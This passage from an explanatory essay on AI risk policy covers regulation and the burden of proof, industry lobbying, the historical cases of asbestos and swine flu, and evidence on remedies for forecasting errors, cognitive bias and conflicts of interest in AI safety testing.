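A law could solve the dilemma of the two companies in the example. If a government fined a company more than 26.2 for racing, both would slow down and each would end up with 49 instead of 45, even if neither changed its mind about the risk. This is why companies that refuse to slow down alone can sincerely ask for regulation, and why Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

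But governments compete too. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Donald Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Each government could reason like a company in the example, but neither seems to share the letter-writers' view of the danger, so they are weak evidence that competition delays safety measures even when the risk is judged correctly. They have cooperated a little. Amodei mentions a hotline between them for reporting AI incidents.

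In the United States, federal legislation has largely stalled. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this may change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though the White House could still resist. Some of the delay comes from ordinary disagreement, because someone who believes that AI companies use fear to win favourable regulation has no reason to hurry. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reports that David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused an Anthropic co-founder of doing this in October 2025.

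Officials who take the risk seriously still have to decide when to act. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and about 100 other experts wrote for governments, calls this choice the evidence dilemma. Its first full edition, in January 2025, warned that rules based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make it too late to prevent the harm. The February 2026 edition described the dilemma again and stressed that AI changes faster than researchers can gather evidence about its risks.

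Needless rules harm people, although the victims are hard to identify. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI brings such cures forward, people will die because of unnecessary delays. A government that slowed AI because of a danger that didn't exist might never discover its mistake, since it would see no disaster whether its rules had worked or had never been needed.

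Waiting helps only if useful evidence arrives in time. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge relevant to weapons, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

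### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is ambiguous, much depends on who has to prove their case. Suppose that an unnecessary rule would cost society $10 billion, and that failing to adopt a necessary one in time would cost $190 billion. Everyone agrees, correctly, that the chance that the rule is necessary is 20%. Adopting it has an expected cost of 0.8 × $10 billion = $8 billion, and waiting has an expected cost of 0.2 × $190 billion = $38 billion. Acting is clearly better, and would be at any probability above

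$$\frac{10}{10 + 190} = 5\%$$

If the law lets the government act only when it can show that the probability of danger is above 50%, officials will have to wait until then, even if everyone has judged the risk correctly. This delay costs $30 billion on average. If companies instead had to prove that there was almost no danger, a 1% risk might block a product worth having.

Anthropic's biology tests show how the same evidence can lead to different outcomes depending on what has to be proved. Since 2024, the company's policy had required its staff to make a positive case that a model was well short of a dangerous level. They couldn't, so in May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards as a precaution. But to persuade other companies and governments to act, it would have had to show that the danger was real, and by its own account its uncertainty made that case weak.

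California has tried both approaches. Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It was mainly meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Under the first version, a developer had to accept strict controls unless it could rule out dangerous capabilities before training a model, so the controls also applied when the evidence was unclear. The developer had to certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury.

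Amendments then moved much of that burden to the state. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, as an earlier draft had required. The attorney general could now seek civil penalties only if harm had already happened or was imminent. Anthropic had asked for such changes, arguing that the state should focus on punishing companies whose failures led to catastrophe. After the amendments, the company said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

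Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered expensive models even in harmless uses while ignoring smaller ones that might be just as dangerous, and he wanted rules based on evidence of how AI was developing. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their own plans for managing catastrophic risk, follow them and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company doesn't have to prove that its model is safe before releasing it, so the public may be harmed before anyone discovers that the company's plan was inadequate.

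Lawsuits after the harm is done aren't enough for the worst risks, though it is tempting to rely on them to make companies pay. A company worth $1.5 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, and after an extinction there would be no court to sue in. Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation, but he doesn't think liability is enough.

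### What lobbying has achieved

A company can also judge a risk correctly and still spend money to block a rule that would reduce it. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $1 billion each and benefit 300 million people by $30 each. The rule is worthwhile, because its benefits total $9 billion and its costs total $5 billion. But each company has good reason to spend millions opposing it, while hardly anyone will give up an afternoon to defend a $30 benefit. The economist Mancur Olson described this imbalance in 1965, and it can arise even when everyone has the facts right.

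AI companies spend much more on politics than they used to. OpenAI's disclosed spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates in favour of AI safeguards. The industry therefore funds both sides, though the opponents of regulation had a large early lead in fundraising.

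The money's effect on legislation is hard to tell. New York's legislature passed an AI safety law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. After heavy industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. According to Mint, the Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic also tried to weaken legislation in both states while publicly supporting oversight. Anthropic's requests for changes to California's SB 1047 are on record, but the company presented them as ways to make the bill work better, and the governor gave other reasons for vetoing it.

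Several large technology companies wanted a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against it in July 2025. Studies of lobbying in general suggest that spending money is more effective for preventing change than for causing it. The political scientist Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found only a weak link between the resources on each side and the result. On most of the issues, policy had not changed after four years. The United States has few rules for advanced AI, so this lack of change favours those who do not want more. Most voters support stricter regulation, but few of them treat AI as their top issue, so politicians risk little by letting a bill fail.

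### Asbestos and swine flu

Asbestos shows how long a government can take to respond even when the evidence is good. In Britain:

- in 1898 the factory inspector Lucy Deane warned that asbestos dust was injuring workers;
- in 1930 a government study found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos textile workers it examined, and dust rules for factories followed in 1931;
- in 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that long-serving asbestos workers had about ten times the normal risk of lung cancer;
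- in 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, including in people who had only lived near the mines;
- in 1985 Britain banned the two most dangerous types, and in 1999 it banned the last.

Gathering evidence took up most of the first 32 years. Once the evidence was strong, the government acted within a year, but its measures applied only to factories and left out most of the builders and insulation workers who handled asbestos later. The need for proof is a weaker excuse for the 44 years between Doll's study and the full ban. More than 2,000 people in Britain still die of mesothelioma each year.

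Some people in the asbestos industry knew about the danger early on. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, the president of an American asbestos company, wrote to a competitor's lawyer, "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". The burden of proof added to the delay. The US Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, but in 1991 a court overturned most of the ban because the agency hadn't shown that less burdensome measures would fail. Officials understood the danger throughout, but 33 years passed before the agency banned the main type still in use, in 2024.

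The delay could be shorter for AI than it was for asbestos, because a test can reveal a dangerous ability in an afternoon, while asbestos diseases take decades to appear. But evidence about an AI model can be out of date within months, which could lengthen the delay. Asbestos never changed, so a study from 1930 was still relevant in 1960.

Governments have also made the opposite mistake. In February 1976, a young soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a new swine flu, and doctors feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. Within weeks, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million. The pandemic never came. By December, more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, and officials stopped the programme because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. Later studies estimated about one extra case per 100,000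 people vaccinated, or several hundred in all.

Ford's advisers may have judged the risk correctly. Those who gave numbers put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, and at those odds it was sensible to prepare. Their mistake was to treat making the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision. At least one adviser had suggested stockpiling the vaccine and using it only if the virus spread. That would have cost nearly as much but spared healthy people the side effects.

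False alarms that lead to needless regulation seem to be less common than people think. In a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation and judged only four to be false alarms, including swine flu. The count depends on their judgement of what was needless, and it can't include products that rules stopped anyone from developing.

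Like the proposal to stockpile the vaccine, the open letter of July 2026 called on governments to develop the means of slowing AI before deciding whether to use them. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan make a similar case for measures that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. They are uncertain how serious the risk is, but they don't think the government needs to settle this before it starts preparing.

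## What has been shown to correct these errors?

A government that prepares to slow AI must still decide when to do so, and it will depend on forecasters, researchers and companies whose judgement has often been poor. Psychologists have spent about fifty years looking for ways to improve such judgement. Some of their methods work, but each suits a particular kind of error, and nearly all the tests were about topics other than AI.

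### Better forecasts from people

The best evidence on training forecasters comes from the Good Judgment Project, the research team that identified the first superforecasters. In tournaments that began in 2011, it gave randomly chosen volunteers less than an hour of training in starting from base rates, averaging different estimates and watching for common biases. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the training improved Brier scores, a measure of forecast accuracy, by 6% to 11% over four years of questions about world politics.

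One aim of such training is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Feedback seems to matter a lot. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) point out in *Debiasing Decisions* that weather forecasters, who soon learn whether it rained, are well calibrated about rain but overconfident about general knowledge. Calibration learned on elections may therefore not carry over to AI. Nobody gets feedback on estimates of extinction, which is why Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk.

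Combining forecasts is easier than training forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That is roughly the difference between an average participant and one who beats 84% of the others. It works because people's individual errors partly cancel out. Suppose that each forecaster's date for a milestone is wrong by a shared error $b$ plus a personal error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The typical error of the average of $n$ forecasts is then

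$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

Averaging forecasts reduces the errors that differ between forecasters but not the error they share. If the shared error is three years and the personal errors have a standard deviation of six years, one forecaster is typically wrong by 6.7 years, the average of 100 forecasters by 3.1, and the average of a million still by three. Averaging therefore couldn't have corrected the AI forecasts that nearly everyone got wrong in the same direction.

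Adding bad forecasters to a team can make its forecasts worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, in which a team of the ten best AI systems trailed a team of ten professional forecasters by 0.26 points a question. A team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12.08 points a question.

Extending the current trend is a better remedy for shared bias because it leaves less room for a forecaster's feeling that progress must soon slow down. Even the median forecasts in the 2022 tournament did not beat trend extension. FrontierMath shows how the method might have worked for AI. The best score on that test rose from 2% in late 2024 to 19% in mid-2025, a gain of 2.4 units of log-odds in about seven months. Repeating that gain every seven months gives 73% in early 2026 and 97% around September. The actual scores were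 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. The projection was too high at first and then nearly right, and it was far closer than the median expert's forecast. But this is one example, chosen afterwards, with a trend drawn through two points, and the method can't be used to forecast extinction because there is no trend to extend.

### AI forecasters

AI systems may soon make good forecasts cheap. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its forecasting test. The test asks about events that haven't happened yet, so no AI can have memorised the answers. Epoch AI explains that some questions come from prediction markets and that a program generates others from data such as share prices.

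The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Its overall score was so close to the superforecasters' that chance could easily explain the difference. It ranked above them on the market questions.

The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, however, so the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answer newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these people worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although experiments have found that teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. But the institute accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

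Another difficulty is that forecasters could see the market price for each market question. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had clearly beaten that price by August, after allowing for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median hadn't either. A near tie between people and machines on these questions may be partly because both stayed close to the market price.

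Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by collecting fresh ones, and its results also point towards parity. Its AI team trailed the professionals by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 on 99 questions in spring 2026. By summer the gap was far too small to distinguish from chance. Hindustan Times reports that in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, for the first time.

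All these contests consist mainly of questions whose answers will be known within months. An AI that does well on them may still underestimate the risk of rare disasters, because the scoring barely penalises this error, whether an AI or a superforecaster makes it.

Much of AI forecasters' success also comes from research that would take people too long. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, writes in Telling the Future (2026) that an AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, the company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. But no such records exist for events that have never happened.

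Habits that help with ordinary questions can make forecasts of AI progress worse. Metaculus instructs its own AI forecasters that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sensible for most elections, but a similar habit made human forecasts of AI too slow. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten. OpenAI released a solution to one in September. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't fix this, because the forecaster raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what fast progress would imply.

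Governments would also want to know whether a particular safety measure would reduce the risk. Nobody can rerun history without the measure to check such a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing AI on Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, replay it many times and compare the results with the AI's prediction. Success in the game would be encouraging, but many more unexpected things can happen in the real world.

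### Training people to notice their biases

Better forecasting methods don't stop people from interpreting evidence to suit themselves. Morewedge and colleagues tested whether a single training session could reduce bias in two experiments with 481 people in Pittsburgh. They randomly assigned participants to play a detective game for about an hour or watch a 30-minute video. The first experiment covered confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits what one already believes), the belief that one is less biased than other people, and the habit of attributing behaviour to character when circumstances caused it. The second covered anchoring and two other biases. The table shows how much participants' bias scores fell.

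| Training | Fall straight afterwards | Fall 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% | 35% |
| Game, second experiment | 32% | 24% |
| Video, first experiment | 19% | 20% |
| Video, second experiment | 26% | 19% |

Everyone received some training, so part of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test again. Several of the researchers had also helped make the game. The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable. People who watched the video were better at naming biases straight afterwards, but the game, which gave players practice and personal feedback, usually reduced the biases more.

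Trials with untrained comparison groups have found smaller effects. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. Pooling the 41 trials with suitable data gave an average improvement of 0.26 standard deviations, which would put a typical trained student ahead of about 60% of untrained ones. None of the trials was clearly free of design flaws. Longer courses may do better. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop, 2026) reports improvements of more than 0.8 standard deviations, lasting up to 16 months, among students who practised for a whole semester. The course reduced four kinds of error but not the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck more likely.

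It is less clear that people use what they learn in bias training when nobody is testing them. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found only 12 studies that had checked for an effect at least two weeks after training, and only one of those looked for it in a realistic new setting. They concluded that there was too little evidence that the training improves real decisions.

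*Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) looked for the effect in 290 business students, who played the detective game either before or after a class exercise. In the exercise, they decided whether a racing team should compete despite a risk of engine failure. Nobody told the students that the game and the exercise were connected. The exercise was based on the decision to launch *Challenger*, and the crucial evidence in both was in the cases where nothing had gone wrong.

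Among the untrained students, 72% made the wrong choice and raced, compared with 59% of the trained students. (The paper's abstract describes this as a 29% reduction, but these shares give about 19%.) A school would have to train seven or eight students to change one decision, and most trained students still chose badly. The students had picked their own training dates, so the two groups may already have differed, though the gap remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for grades and several other differences.

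*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) is the closest anyone has come to testing this on people who judge catastrophic risks. The researchers gave 40 minutes of training to 71 analysts who help a European government assess dangers such as floods, terrorism and nuclear accidents, and to 118 students. Confirmation bias fell moderately in both groups. There was again no untrained group, and the researchers didn't check whether the analysts' risk estimates became more accurate. People's opinions of how biased they were had no relation to how much confirmation bias they showed, so asking experts to declare their own biases would achieve little.

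A simpler technique is to consider the opposite, which means asking why one's first judgement might be wrong. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty studies on both sides of the question. Telling people to be fair did not reduce their bias towards the studies they agreed with. The bias disappeared when the researchers told people to ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if the same methods had produced the opposite result. An AI researcher could ask the same question about a reassuring safety test from her own company.

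The technique can backfire if people try to list too many alternatives. Lawrence Sanna and colleagues found in 2002 that people who tried to list ten ways a past event could have turned out differently saw the real outcome as *more* inevitable. They had struggled to think of ten, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were far-fetched.

None of these studies tested judgements of AI risk, and nobody seems to have published one that did. Field's short readings and the eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worried specialists were meant to persuade people, not to reduce bias, and changed their views little. Davies and Roy-Stang propose remedies for AI policy, such as giving each official the options in a different random order, but haven't tested them there. Researchers could test whether training helps without knowing the true risk. They could train a random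 half of a group, then ask some people in each half for the chance of extinction as a percentage and others for the odds. If the two formats produced closer answers among the trained people than among the untrained, the training would have made their estimates more reliable.

Changing how a question presents information can also work better than training the person who answers it. Drivers tend to think that going from 34 to 50 miles per gallon saves more fuel than going from 16 to 20. Over 100 miles, the first change saves 0.9 gallons and the second saves 1.25. Morewedge and colleagues cite evidence that people see this more easily when the figures are in gallons per 100 miles. No one has found an equally good format for the risk of extinction. Until someone does, surveys could ask in several formats and publish all the answers.

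### Disclosing a conflict of interest or removing it

Requiring people to disclose their interests, the usual remedy for commercial bias, can make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people who had briefly seen a jar of coins guessed its value after getting a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it closely. Advisers suggested about $16 on average when they were paid for the guesser's accuracy, about $20 when they were paid more for a higher guess, and about $24 when the guesser also knew about that incentive.

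The guessers trusted the advice less after the disclosure, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, so they did worse than guessers who didn't know about the conflict. The advisers may have expected the guessers to discount what they said, or felt that a fair warning entitled them to exaggerate. Disclosure has worked better where advisers could avoid the conflict. In experiments that Sunita Sah and Loewenstein published in 2014, advisers who had to disclose a conflict often chose not to have one. A professor can avoid a conflict by turning down a company's consulting fees, but an AI company can't avoid having an interest in selling AI. That interest is already obvious, so disclosing it would tell people little.

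Independent testing removes more of the conflict of interest. The best experiment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, but 59% actually did. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed the system for a random half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors became 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The changes were made together, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

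Independent testing of AI in 2026 looks more like the old system in Gujarat. Government institutes in Britain and the United States and private groups such as METR test some models, but the companies largely decide which testers to admit and what to show them. California's SB 53 doesn't require outside tests. Testers do find faults. In September 2025 OpenAI said that US government testers had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, and that it fixed them within one business day. But a company can still release a model despite the testers' doubts, as OpenAI did with Astra. Nobody has measured whether outside testing makes a company's own view of the risk more accurate.

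Employees can correct a company's account if they can speak out without losing their livelihood. In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. In healthcare, the law often gives whistleblowers a share of the money recovered. The gap is large, though industries differ in other ways too, and a reward isn't the same as protection from dismissal.

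Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the demand after journalists reported it. Under the old terms, Jacob Coxon could have lost his OpenAI shares for a post like his. Since January 2026, SB 53 has barred large AI developers from punishing staff whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks if they report such a danger to the authorities or to managers. It also requires an anonymous way for them to report one inside the company. The law might not have protected Coxon, who worked on pretraining and posted his warning on X. There is little evidence yet of the law's effect, and California's first annual summary of these reports is due in 2027.

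Companies can also set a threshold for action before they know a test's results, which makes a bad result harder to explain away. Medicine offers some evidence that committing in advance works. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance. So large a fall is hard to explain without the new rule, although other things also changed over the same years.

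AI companies' safety policies contain thresholds of this kind. The clearest sign that they affect decisions is that Anthropic tightened its safeguards as a precaution in May 2025. But Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause, and OpenAI can relax its requirements if a rival is careless. Thresholds will therefore restrain companies reliably only if an outside body has to approve any change to them.

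| Error | Best-supported remedy | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter among individual forecasters | Median of many competent forecasts | Strong for short-run questions |
| Whole groups expecting AI to progress too slowly | Starting from the current trend | Moderate; fails if the trend breaks |
| Risk estimates that change with the wording | Asking in several formats and publishing all the answers | Weak; exposes the error without correcting it |
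| Favouring evidence that fits one's beliefs | Practice with feedback, and considering the opposite | Moderate in general; untested on AI risk |
| Commercial bias in safety tests | Testers whom the company neither chooses nor pays | Strong in one pollution trial; little for AI |
| Worried employees staying silent | Legal protection and rewards | Moderate for rewards in fraud cases; little for AI |
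| Excusing a bad result afterwards | Thresholds fixed in advance that the company can't change alone | Moderate in medicine; one clear case in AI |
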